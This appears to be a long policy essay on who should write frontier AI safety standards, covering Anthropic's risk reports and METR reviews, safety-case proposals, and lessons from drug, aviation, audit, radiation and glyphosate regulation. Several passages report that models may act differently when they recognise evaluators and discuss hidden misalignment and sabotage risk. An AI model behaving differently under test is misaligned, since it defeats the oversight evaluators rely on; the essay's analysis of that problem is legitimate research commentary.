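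Anthropic's policy used to be stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the original 2023 version, the company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. In February 2026 it turned its strictest conditions into recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It reasoned that if one company paused, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it added that this situation had not yet arisen. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin included the change in a list of complaints about the company, and Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic thus removed the part of its policy that could have stopped its own work, although the critics predicted that people like those at Anthropic would raise the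 bar.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives an example of a passing argument. The company makes eight claims to defend its models against the suspicion that they are misaligned, meaning that they have goals their makers did not intend. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment throughout its behaviour without anyone noticing. Another is that, if one did, the company's precautions would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm.

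Suppose "very unlikely" means 2% and "somewhat likely" means 60%. The chance that such a model exists and the precautions fail would then be 2% × 40%, or 0.8%. Even if a tenth of those cases ended in catastrophe, the risk would be 8 in 10,000, eight times the looser threshold in the example. The percentages are invented, but they show how the same argument could satisfy a reviewer who was asked whether the risk is low and still miss a numerical threshold by a wide margin.

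According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists by ai.rud.is, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low". It also revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons after finding a gap in its safety filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, which suggests that a company judging its own safeguards can pass them by mistake.

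METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments several times. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. In May 2026 it examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". A reviewer looking for an excuse to fail the model could have stopped there, but METR accepted the conclusion because its own tests and the lack of public reports of such automation supported it.

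The October review of the misalignment argument was less thorough. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own document, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. Since then METR has had what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". Anthropic is also working with the nonprofit SecureBio and with Accenture, a large consulting firm that is not really part of the safety community.

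Crossing a threshold is different from failing a standard. Under Anthropic's policy, one sign of danger is that AI capabilities improve as much in one year as they would otherwise have in two, probably because AI is doing the research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) found it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Anthropic has since said that it has met its threshold. That means more security research, closer logging of its AI development and an outside review, but not an automatic halt.

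These verdicts are poor evidence for an impossible bar, though they come mostly from one evaluator looking at one company.

### Safety-case templates and academic proposals

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at GovAI and UK AISI, gives a worked template for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyber-attacks. The developer works out how an attacker might use the model, then turns each route into test tasks. If the model fails the tasks, and the tasks fairly represent real attacks, the developer can conclude that the model adds little to the danger.

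That argument was reasonable in 2024. It is much less useful for today's strongest models. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote, points out that some of them have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws. A developer with such a model would need a different argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests arguing either that effective safeguards surround the model or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Both are harder to establish than inability, because a tester has to consider everything that clever attackers, or the model itself, might try.

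The safety case is also difficult to borrow from older industries. Britain formally introduced it for nuclear power in 1965, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition under which the developer shows that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A reactor has one application, but people use a general-purpose model for whatever they like, so its developer has to either cover a vast range of uses or restrict them.

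The academic proposals for affirmative safety go further than the company policies. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving a developer a group of perhaps 100 models that all behave identically and testing whether it can find the deceptive ones by examining only their internal workings. They acknowledged in 2024 that research on model internals had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. No evaluator appears to have judged a frontier model against their illustrative limit of 1 in 100,000 for loss of control, and it is hard to see how one could.

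*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also supports affirmative safety, but as a way to encourage release in stages, which only makes sense if developers can meet the standard.

Other researchers have graded the company policies and found them too loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave an earlier version of Anthropic's policy 10% on two criteria. Anthropic had promised to reduce some risks to "acceptable levels" without defining those levels, and had given little reason to think its planned safeguards would be enough. If graders like these wrote the standard, the current policies would probably fail. But a company could fix much of what they objected to by stating and explaining its risk limits, without changing the model.

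*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) comes much closer to what the critics fear. It describes a hypothetical single project to build AGI, which would have to make a safety case at each checkpoint. If it could not, it should stop there, even if the only reason was that nobody yet understood such systems well enough. The paper accepts that watertight cases for very advanced models may be impossible before training. For examples of thresholds, it refers readers to a table by Wasil and colleagues, who offered their figures only as illustrations. Placeholder numbers can become defaults this way without anyone arguing for them.

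### Proposals that amount to a halt

*Taking control* (2023) proposes banning AI development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer has affirmative evidence of safety. For example, a company might have to know every fact its model has learned, understand how the model reaches its conclusions, and be able to prevent it from ever producing certain content. The paper concedes that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". Adopting the rule before they learn how would stop all development above the limit.

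The critics' sixth premise, that the requirement would work as a ban, is therefore true of this proposal. But there is little sign that groups with such proposals have drafted actual standards. The experts who led the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice came mainly from universities and policy institutes, and the named drafters of the White House accord and California's law include no group whose condition amounts to a halt. Such groups can still lobby legislators, and a list of employers does not show what each drafter privately wanted.

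### How a passable bar could rise

The critics have a better argument about how the standard might change later. If Congress required every frontier developer to make "a strong argument" for safety and created an agency to judge the arguments, the agency might accept something like Anthropic's August report in its first year. A few years later, with different staff, it might demand numerical estimates, or proof that no hidden misalignment exists. Developers would then be unable to pass a test they had built their businesses around, even though the wording of the law had not changed.

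Vague criteria make it easier to set a bar that no developer could pass, and the people who write them know the criteria will change. Anthropic revised its policy four times between February and July 2026, and its August report lists updated thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. It also recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate. Those third parties would have a good deal of power to raise the bar.

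The best-documented change so far was in the other direction, when Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. Anthropic also wrote a draft bill under which, in Calvin's reading, the government would have to clear "an enormously high bar" before it could block a model. This is nearly the reverse of an affirmative safety requirement, and it came from the company that the White House accuses of spreading fear. But Anthropic has an obvious reason to loosen rules that would stop it from selling its models. A regulator has no sales to protect and may get more blame for a disaster than for a delay, so the company's record doesn't show what a regulator would do.

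### What nobody can yet demonstrate

A rising bar would matter less if developers could meet it with better evidence, but at present they would struggle to, because testing methods are falling behind the models. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning models score so highly that the tests no longer distinguish a capable model from a more capable one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

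Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. In August researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported that models changed their behaviour according to who they seemed to be talking to (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the person was presented as an AI company employee. Some older models showed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," said Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce.

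Suppose there is a 1% chance that a dangerous model can recognise every test and behave well throughout. A dangerous model would then pass every test at least 1% of the time, so a perfect score could multiply the odds that the model is safe by at most 100, even after a thousand tests. The worried expert would end at odds of at most 900 to 1, and the calm expert at 9,900 to 1. Both would have to fail the model under the looser threshold of 1 in 10,000, though the calm expert would only just do so.

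That result does not depend on either expert's ideology. If the best available evidence is worth 100 to 1, a nuclear engineer, an accountant or an economist who had never heard of effective altruism would face the same limit. Any of them who promised to verify a risk of 1 in a million would be claiming knowledge they did not have.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the people best placed to write a standard, agrees that the knowledge is missing. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra says that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that the "basic prerequisites" for a conversation about safety standards do not yet exist. Cotra also considers the companies' claims too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. An ideologue with a finished standard to impose would have little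 reason to say these things.

This reply has a limit, because drafters who face the same scientific ignorance can still respond to it differently. They could forbid development until the evidence arrives, accept a weaker argument in the meantime, or require companies to publish what they know and postpone their own decision. People close to the safety community have recommended each of these. *Taking control* recommended prohibition. Koessler and colleagues advised companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds until risk estimates become more reliable. *Trust but Verify* favours California's approach as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Its advisers and writers included people who have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and Coefficient Giving.

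A drafter who thinks delay does little harm and extinction would be a total loss will lean towards prohibition, while one who expects AI to cure diseases soon will lean towards release. So a drafter's values can determine whether a model goes ahead, even though they don't affect how much the tests can prove.

An impossible threshold might not stop development. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds can give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. A developer that could not honestly show a risk below 1 in a million might hire someone willing to calculate one. If a regulator without its own experts accepted that figure, the rule would stop only the careful companies.

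## How do other regulated fields handle experts with interests or causes?

Regulators of medicines, aircraft, company accounts and nuclear power all rely on experts who have something at stake, because few people learn enough about these subjects without working in them. Most regulators let these experts take part, make them declare their interests, and leave the final decision to a public body. Their rules on financial interests are detailed and partly effective, but regulators have no equally good way to handle experts who share a cause or school of thought. When the US Food and Drug Administration excluded advisers for their opinions, it removed only people who doubted the products under review.

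### Medicines

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the US. In difficult cases it asks a committee of outside doctors and scientists to vote on a recommendation. Drug companies hire many of the same specialists to develop and test their products. By the early 1990s the law treated so many relationships as conflicts of interest that "virtually no advisory committee member is untouched", according to *Ensuring Committee Integrity*. The National Academies produced that report after the FDA's commissioner asked them to solve the problem.

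Criminal law bars an FDA adviser from taking part in a matter that affects the finances of the adviser, a spouse or an employer, and even a single share counts. The FDA can waive the ban if its need for the adviser outweighs the risk. Before each meeting, members report their investments, jobs, patents, grants and consulting fees, and an official reads out the relevant conflicts when the meeting opens. In the mid-2000s, the FDA automatically excluded advisers who held more than $100,000 in an affected company, but it could grant waivers for smaller holdings.

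*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of them, at least one voter declared a conflict, but only 1% of members' appearances ended in recusal. Voters with any conflict were about 10% more likely to favour the drug. Removing them would have made the vote less favourable at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8, but would not have reversed any result. The study could show little about ties to the drug's own maker, because only 11 meetings could be used for that comparison.

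The research came from Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure. Its finding that no result would have changed did little to help its campaign, which makes the finding more credible. A 2005 meeting on three painkillers, which the study did not cover, would have supported the campaign better. There, people who had taken consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for the other voters. Without the consultants, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

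A larger study found that the type of tie matters. Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members over 15 years. Members with a financial interest only in the company seeking approval had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour as members with no ties. Members who sat on advisory boards only for that company had 4.97 times the odds. If a member without ties had a 50% chance of voting yes, the chances for these two groups would be about 60% and 83%. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no clear bias.

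A third study, *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval when it used the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, and a link with votes against approval when it used a broader one. Members' expertise and other characteristics explained more of their voting than conflicts did. None of these studies can easily show that payments change minds, because companies, like AI donors, may prefer to pay people who already agree with them.

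Pham-Kanter's result suggests that a researcher who owns shares only in Anthropic is a greater concern than an evaluator who works with several competing developers. It provides no evidence about a donor with no product to sell.

The FDA does not have to follow its advisory committees' advice. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that the agency usually did so between 2010 and 2021, and that when the two disagreed, the agency was more often the one favouring approval. An overly cautious committee can therefore delay or embarrass a company but cannot ban a drug.

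The committees also have seats for patients and consumers, which ought to bring in people from outside the profession. But Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) found in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that at 38% of meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group that took drug company money. At 11% of meetings, the group's donors included the company whose drug was under review. Many of the ties went undisclosed. Anyone who wanted public representatives to help write an AI standard would have to check who funds the groups that offer to provide them.

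In 2026 the FDA also had a dispute over advisers who shared a cause. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, favours wider use of certain peptides, short chains of amino acids that wellness influencers promote. In June the Associated Press reported that a panel on these products would include people who promote them (Perrone, 2026, *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*). FDA staff raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. The panel then voted narrowly to let pharmacies make four peptides that the agency had banned three years earlier over safety concerns. Fidler (2026) noted in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* that substantive evidence of their benefits and safety was lacking.

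The close votes show that the enthusiasts did not control the whole panel. Still, an elected government that picks the experts can fill a committee with people who share its cause. This is a problem for proposals to resolve the AI dispute simply by giving the White House control of the testers. In September the FDA (2026) announced a nationwide recruitment drive to bring a wider range of views onto its committees.

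### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) depends on industry even more than the FDA does. It has never employed enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees approve much of the work on its behalf. Under a system it adopted in 2005, a company such as Boeing selects and manages these employees. During the certification of the 737 MAX, Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 staff, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

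Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. In 2020 the House transportation committee blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient" oversight by the FAA.

The committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but none of them told the agency. In a 2016 survey at Boeing, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had perceived undue pressure.

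The limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours did not help either. Boeing assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds, so it put this failure in a milder class to which the limit did not apply. A developer assessing its own model could likewise comply with a strict threshold by making a lenient assumption.

The inquiries disagreed about delegation. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about the software to assess it independently, and saw signs of undue pressure on Boeing's representatives. A committee appointed by the US transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and that delegation was an essential part of it. In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve each employee who acts for it, and introduced fines for managers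 who interfere with those employees. In 2025 the FAA began letting Boeing issue some final safety certificates for the MAX again, a power it had taken away in 2019.

Boeing's employees knew the aircraft better than any outsider could have, but they worked for a company that wanted it approved, and they didn't need an ideology to misjudge it. Critics who want AI companies' engineers, rather than safety researchers, to write the standard would be accepting the risk that an employer's interests distort expert judgment.

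### Auditors and brokers

Until 2002, American accountants mostly policed one another through peer review. Then the energy company Enron collapsed after hiding its debts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work for the company.

In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, Congress created a board to inspect auditors and set their standards. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, appoints the board's five members and can reject its rules. Congress wanted the accounting profession's knowledge on the board, but it limited accountants to two seats so they could never form a majority. The law also bars audit firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

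The pool of experts remained small. Four firms audit nearly all of the largest American companies, and many inspectors once worked for one of them. KPMG, one of the four, hired people from the board who obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, and it paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Even so, outside inspectors find many problems that peer review might have missed. In 2023 they found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed, though they deliberately choose some of the riskier ones. Companies still pay their own auditors, and an experiment with pollution auditors in India gives reason to distrust that arrangement.

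Brokerage firms have kept more self-government. FINRA, the model for the AI companies' planned Standards Authority, writes rules for them, examines them and punishes them. Its record is mixed. An internal review in 2009 found that FINRA and its predecessor had received credible warnings about the financier Allen Stanford from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005, years before the authorities stopped his $7 billion fraud. FINRA also missed Bernard Madoff's fraud. The SEC missed it too, despite repeated tips, so a public regulator would not necessarily have done better.

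FINRA's public records of brokers' conduct have let outsiders check how well its discipline works. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used them to show that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, and 44% of the advisers who lost their jobs found new ones in the industry within a year. An AI self-regulator that kept its members' incidents confidential would prevent this kind of research.

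Private experts at FINRA do most of the work of regulating American brokers, but the SEC, a public body, can overrule them. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

### Radiation

Experts' financial interests are the main concern in medicines, aviation and finance. The dispute over low doses of radiation is closer to the one over AI safety, because critics say like-minded scientists based the rules on their own fears.

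High doses of radiation cause cancer. Regulators estimate the risk from low doses with the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that risk is proportional to dose, even at the lowest doses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) puts the added chance of a fatal cancer at about 5.8 in 10,000 per rem, a unit of radiation dose. About one in five Americans dies of cancer anyway. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a small addition, researchers would have to compare about 7 million people exposed to one rem with 7 million similar people who were not. For a tenth of a rem, they would need about 750 million in each group.

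Scientists therefore have to extrapolate, and they disagree about how. Some think the model underestimates the risk, while others think small doses are harmless or even beneficial, according to *The scientific nature of the linear no-threshold (LNT) model*. *The Radiation Issue in Cardiology* lists the International Commission on Radiological Protection and the United Nations' radiation committee among the model's supporters. The French Academy of Sciences and the American Nuclear Society have said it overestimates the risk. The Health Physics Society, a group of radiation safety specialists, opposes using such estimates below 5 rem, the annual limit for American radiation workers.

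The critics also object to who chose the model. A genetics panel of the US National Academy of Sciences recommended it in 1956. *The 10th anniversary of the publication of genes and environment*, a memoir by an opponent of the model, reports that the Rockefeller Foundation paid for the panel's work and that one of the foundation's officers chaired it. Of the 17 members, 13 were geneticists, and most already believed that every dose was harmful. The memoir claims that the panel did not discuss the matter significantly.

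This case is very similar to the charge against AI safety researchers because both involve one wealthy foundation, one discipline and one shared fear. The memoir is a hostile source, and calls the model "faked". If its description of the panel is right, the panel's make-up was a good reason to check its conclusion, and later scientists did. Half a century later, an American committee, BEIR VII, reviewed the world's evidence after what *The Radiation Issue in Cardiology* describes as extensive efforts to avoid conflicts of interest. The committee also concluded that the linear model fitted the data best.

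A founding panel can still have lasting influence by deciding which side bears the burden of proof. When three petitions asked the NRC to abandon the linear no-threshold model, its advisory committee on medical isotopes recommended keeping it "in the absence of definitive refutation". In a statement the NRC published, one commissioner voted against weakening the rules "without convincing scientific evidence that low doses of radiation are not harmful". The agency rejected the petitions in *Linear No-Threshold Model and Standards for Protection Against Radiation* (2021). *Epidemiology Without Biology*, which opposes the model, asks why those who defend it should not have to prove that low doses do harm. If a decisive study needs millions of people, whichever side has to supply the proof will probably lose. The burden of proof matters in the same way for AI safety.

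The radiation rules are also an example of a standard that may have become stricter without any change in its wording. The NRC requires its licensees to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already below the legal limit. The phrase was meant to make operators weigh costs against benefits. In 2026 the agency argued that people had come to read it as "as low as possible", which raised costs without a matching gain in safety (Zhang, 2026, *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*). Michigan Public's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared the requirement to adding a second rule on top of a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit.

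President Trump had ordered the NRC in May 2025 to reconsider both the model and the phrase. The agency proposed to keep the model, because it knew of no alternative that was ready for use, and to drop the phrase. Under the proposal, an operator whose workers receive less than 5 rem a year could decline further protection that costs too much. The suggested limit is $5,200 per person-rem, which is equivalent to sparing one person one rem. A measure that spared 20 workers a tenth of a rem each would save two person-rem, so it would be worth up to $10,400. The NRC originally calculated the $5,200 by multiplying its cancer estimate by a value of about $9 million per life.

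The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected that the change had no technical basis. In a sense that is true, since how much to spend on avoiding a small risk is a question about values. The NRC kept the scientists' risk estimate and proposed changing how much caution to require. A government that found AI safety researchers too cautious could do the same, but it would first need measurements as definite as 5.8 in 10,000.

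### Glyphosate and cancer

In March 2015, 17 scientists met at the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, and classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". They judged the evidence to be limited in people and sufficient in animals. The European Food Safety Authority, the European Chemicals Agency and the US Environmental Protection Agency all came to the opposite view. The classification prompted thousands of lawsuits against Monsanto, which had invented the product.

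Monsanto's defenders accused IARC of activism. Christopher Portier, an American statistician who advised the working group without a vote, also worked part-time for an environmental campaign group. Within weeks of the decision, he agreed to work for law firms preparing cancer claims. Aaron Blair, who chaired the working group, knew of unpublished data from a study of American pesticide users that showed no clear link with non-Hodgkin lymphoma. IARC considers only published research, so the working group did not use the data. The study was published in 2018, covered more than 54,000 people and found no overall link.

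Documents from the lawsuits showed that Monsanto had planned before the decision to "orchestrate outcry" against it, and that its employees had secretly helped to write scientific papers. In late 2025 a journal retracted an influential review from 2000 that had declared glyphosate safe, partly because of concerns that Monsanto staff had written some of it.

These facts about people do not explain why the agencies disagreed. *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent* reports on a workshop whose participants concluded that the agencies had mainly differed over how to interpret the animal experiments. The participants rejected the explanation often given, that IARC has a narrower task because it assesses whether a substance can cause cancer at all, not how likely it is to do so in normal use.

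Researchers can analyse an animal cancer experiment by testing whether tumours become more common as the dose rises, called a trend test, or by comparing each dosed group separately with the undosed animals. Under the EPA's own guidelines, a positive result in either test is enough to rule out chance. But both the EPA and the European Food Safety Authority discounted some positive trends partly because the separate comparisons were negative.

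Suppose two independent tests each have a 50% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. An agency that accepts either test will detect 75% of real effects and raise a false alarm about 10% of the time. An agency that requires both will detect 25% of real effects and raise a false alarm about 0.25% of the time. The real tests share data, so the gap would be smaller, but the choice still matters a lot. There is a reason to require both, because researchers examine many kinds of tumour in each experiment and some will increase by chance.

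In 2022 a US appeals court threw out the EPA's conclusion on glyphosate and cancer, partly because the agency had not followed its own guidelines. The judges could compare what the agency did with what it had promised to do, without deciding whether glyphosate causes cancer or who was an activist. *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity* (Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues, 2017) sets out the European side of the argument and was written by people from the agencies that had made the assessment. Because both sides published their reasoning, outsiders could find the exact step where they disagreed. Outsiders could not do that with the Trump administration's confidential framework for reviewing AI models.

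### Whether a belief is a conflict of interest

Researchers disagree about whether to treat an expert's convictions like financial interests. In 2010 Mark Cope and David Allison, who studied obesity, described "white hat bias". *Is There an Academic Bias against Low-Energy Sweeteners?* quotes their definition of it as distortion "in the service of what may be perceived as righteous ends". Cope and Allison had looked at how later papers cited two trials on sugary drinks, and found that most of those papers overstated the trials' evidence against the drinks.

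Readers of the later papers could be misled even if the trials themselves were sound. Something similar could happen if AI researchers repeatedly cited an alarming experiment without its caveats. Cope and Allison both disclosed that they had received money from food and drink companies. That funding is a reason to check their count, which anyone can do by reading the same papers. *The impact of investigator bias in nutrition research* says that others have since reported white hat bias in research on breastfeeding and artificial sweeteners.

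Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, object to grouping beliefs with payments and propose some tests for telling them apart. It must be possible, at least in theory, to get rid of a conflict of interest. A researcher can sell shares, for example, but can't get rid of their training. A conflict also pushes in a consistent direction, as when industry sponsorship biases results towards the sponsor's product. Its influence can reach far beyond one person, because a sponsor's money acts as "a megaphone" for the views the sponsor favours.

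Some fear that treating strong beliefs as conflicts of interest will exclude industry's critics and leave its allies in place. In a 2005 Scottish case, a judge considered a tobacco company's well-paid experts less biased than the smoker's unpaid experts, who had spent their careers on the subject.

The FDA had made a similar mistake in 2009. Four days before a committee was due to review the blood thinner prasugrel, the drug's manufacturer, Eli Lilly, called the agency about an expert who had criticised it, and the FDA removed him for an "intellectual conflict". A senior official later admitted the mistake, according to Lenzer (2016), in *When is a point of view a conflict of interest?*. When Lenzer asked, the agency could not name any adviser it had removed for being too enthusiastic about a product. Bero and Grundy add that, in the analysis they cite, every removal for an intellectual conflict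 was followed by a decision that favoured industry.

Others think Bero and Grundy give too little weight to belief. *Beyond Money* argues that moral convictions may sway a professional more than money does, because the person's integrity and standing among like-minded colleagues depend on them. That could apply equally to a safety researcher whose friends all fear AI and an engineer whose friends all expect it to cure cancer. *Understanding "interests"* reports growing evidence that non-financial interests can cause problems, though researchers have studied them much less than financial ones.

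Bero and Grundy's weakest argument is that no one can predict which way a belief will bias a scientist. That is true if the scientist is known only to want fame, but if the scientist has publicly called for a product to be banned, it is easy to guess which way any bias would go.

A researcher's own fear of catastrophe would not count as a conflict of interest under their tests, because nobody can sell a belief. A large grant from Coefficient Giving comes closer to being one. The researcher could give it up, and the same donor's grants to dozens of other organisations can amplify one outlook across a field, much as Bero and Grundy say industry sponsorship does. The critics disagree about whether the grants push in a consistent direction. The evidence of bias is strongest for sponsors with a product whose sales depend on the result, and Coefficient Giving has no such product.

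### How medical guideline panels handle both

Panels that write treatment guidelines for doctors have had to deal with both financial interests and strong beliefs, because leading specialists often have both. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) asks panel members to declare both. *Managing Conflicts of Interest* gives the definitions NICE has used. A payment to the member within the past 12 months is a personal financial interest, and a payment to the member's department is a separate category. A non-financial interest can be a clear opinion reached through research, a public statement that might reasonably seem to prejudice the member's reading of the evidence, or an office in an advocacy group.

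By that definition, someone would have to declare having signed an open letter calling for AI development to slow down, or having called the risks a hoax. Depending on the interest, a member of a NICE panel may take part fully, stay out of one discussion or leave the panel.

The American College of Chest Physicians used a stricter scheme for its 2012 guidelines on blood clots. It gave intellectual conflicts the same weight as financial ones, and put an expert in research methods with no important conflict in charge of each chapter. Specialists with strong views on a question could explain the evidence but were not supposed to help decide the recommendation. The drawback is that the people deciding may know less about the disease than the specialists advising them.

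In the early 1990s, the National Academies suggested to the FDA that an advisory committee member who had shown a lack of objectivity on a matter should give up the vote but could still answer questions as a witness. They warned that scientists would resent this and that the FDA would have to rely largely on members to report their own commitments.

Bero and Grundy would rather add opposing views than remove existing ones. In their model for a panel that awards research grants, fewer than half the members may have financial conflicts, the chair may have none, and members with a relevant conflict stay out of the decision it affects. To cover other interests, each candidate writes a short statement about their background and outlook, which the organisers use to find missing views. The panel later publishes a summary so that readers can judge how its membership affected the result.

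Their approach is easier to apply than a test of open-mindedness, because a panel can count how many of its members hold a view without judging whether any of them would abandon it. It works only if the organisers know which views are worth including.

### What carries over to AI

Other regulated fields also rely on small pools of experts who have something at stake and are suspected of all thinking alike. None of these fields has solved the problem by finding experts without interests, and the FDA's experience suggests that attempts to screen out opinions are easy to abuse. But the older regulators have advantages that AI regulation lacks.

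| Field | Experts' usual ties | Harm that anyone can count | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines (US) | Fees, shares and grants from drug companies | Deaths and side effects in trials and in use | FDA |
| Aircraft (US) | Jobs with the manufacturer | Crashes and failures per flight-hour | FAA |
| Company audits (US) | Fees from the audited company | False accounts and investors' losses | SEC |
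| Radiation (US) | A shared school of thought, some industry ties | Cancers at high doses, but not at low ones | NRC |
| Cancer hazards | A shared school of thought, ties to industry or to litigation | Tumours in animals and cancers in people | National and European regulators |
| Frontier AI | Shared donors and beliefs, company jobs and shares | Some present harms, but no catastrophe so far | Mostly the developer |

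Accident records matter because they show when experts were wrong. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash, regardless of what Boeing's representatives had certified. If AI experts set a limit on the chance of losing control of a model, and the limit is ten times too loose or too strict, years could pass without any event that reveals the error. Even in medicine, excessive caution is harder to detect than excessive leniency, since nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if the FDA had approved a drug sooner. But researchers can compare countries that approved the drug at different times. They could do the same for AI if governments adopted different rules, though a model released in one country can quickly affect the others.

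The older fields also have a common unit for measuring harm. The NRC can put a dollar value on reducing radiation because it measures exposure in rems and harm in cancers, and a critic who thinks $5,200 is too much can propose another figure. AI safety has no such unit for deception or loss of control.

The largest practical difference between these fields and AI is who makes the final decision. The FDA can overrule its advisers, the SEC can overrule FINRA, and courts can overrule both agencies. The European Commission has comparable power over AI models sold in Europe, but the United States has no agency whose approval a developer needs before releasing a model. Without one, an expert's recommendation either has no force or becomes the decision, because no official decides whether the company must follow it.

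Some AI harms are much more like those in the older fields. Investigators can count the applicants whom hiring software rejects, or the people who lose money to AI-assisted fraud, so regulators could borrow the methods of medicine and finance with few changes. For catastrophic risks, the nearest precedent is low-dose radiation. Scientists have some seventy years of data on radiation, including long studies of the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but still disagree about the risk from the lowest doses.

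## What rules would keep one community from controlling the standard?

The most direct protection is to let a public body, rather than the evaluators, decide how much risk is acceptable. Rules about money can also help, and the best evidence for them comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India, where random assignment, payment from a common fund and regular re-checks prevented about 80% of false passes. These rules are much better at stopping a client from buying a result than at correcting a belief the evaluators share.

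### Disclosure of money, jobs and opinions

A disclosure rule would require anyone who writes or applies a standard to publish a list of their funders, employers, investments and public statements about AI. Outsiders could then check whether the experts depend on a few donors and come from one community, without having to piece this together from grant lists and forum accounts.

Evaluators have already written some rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has published minimum conditions for independent evaluation, called AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the ties among the members. For example, Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce.

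A second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), lists gaps in AEF-1. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and is lenient about ties through family and friends. AEF-1 also lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

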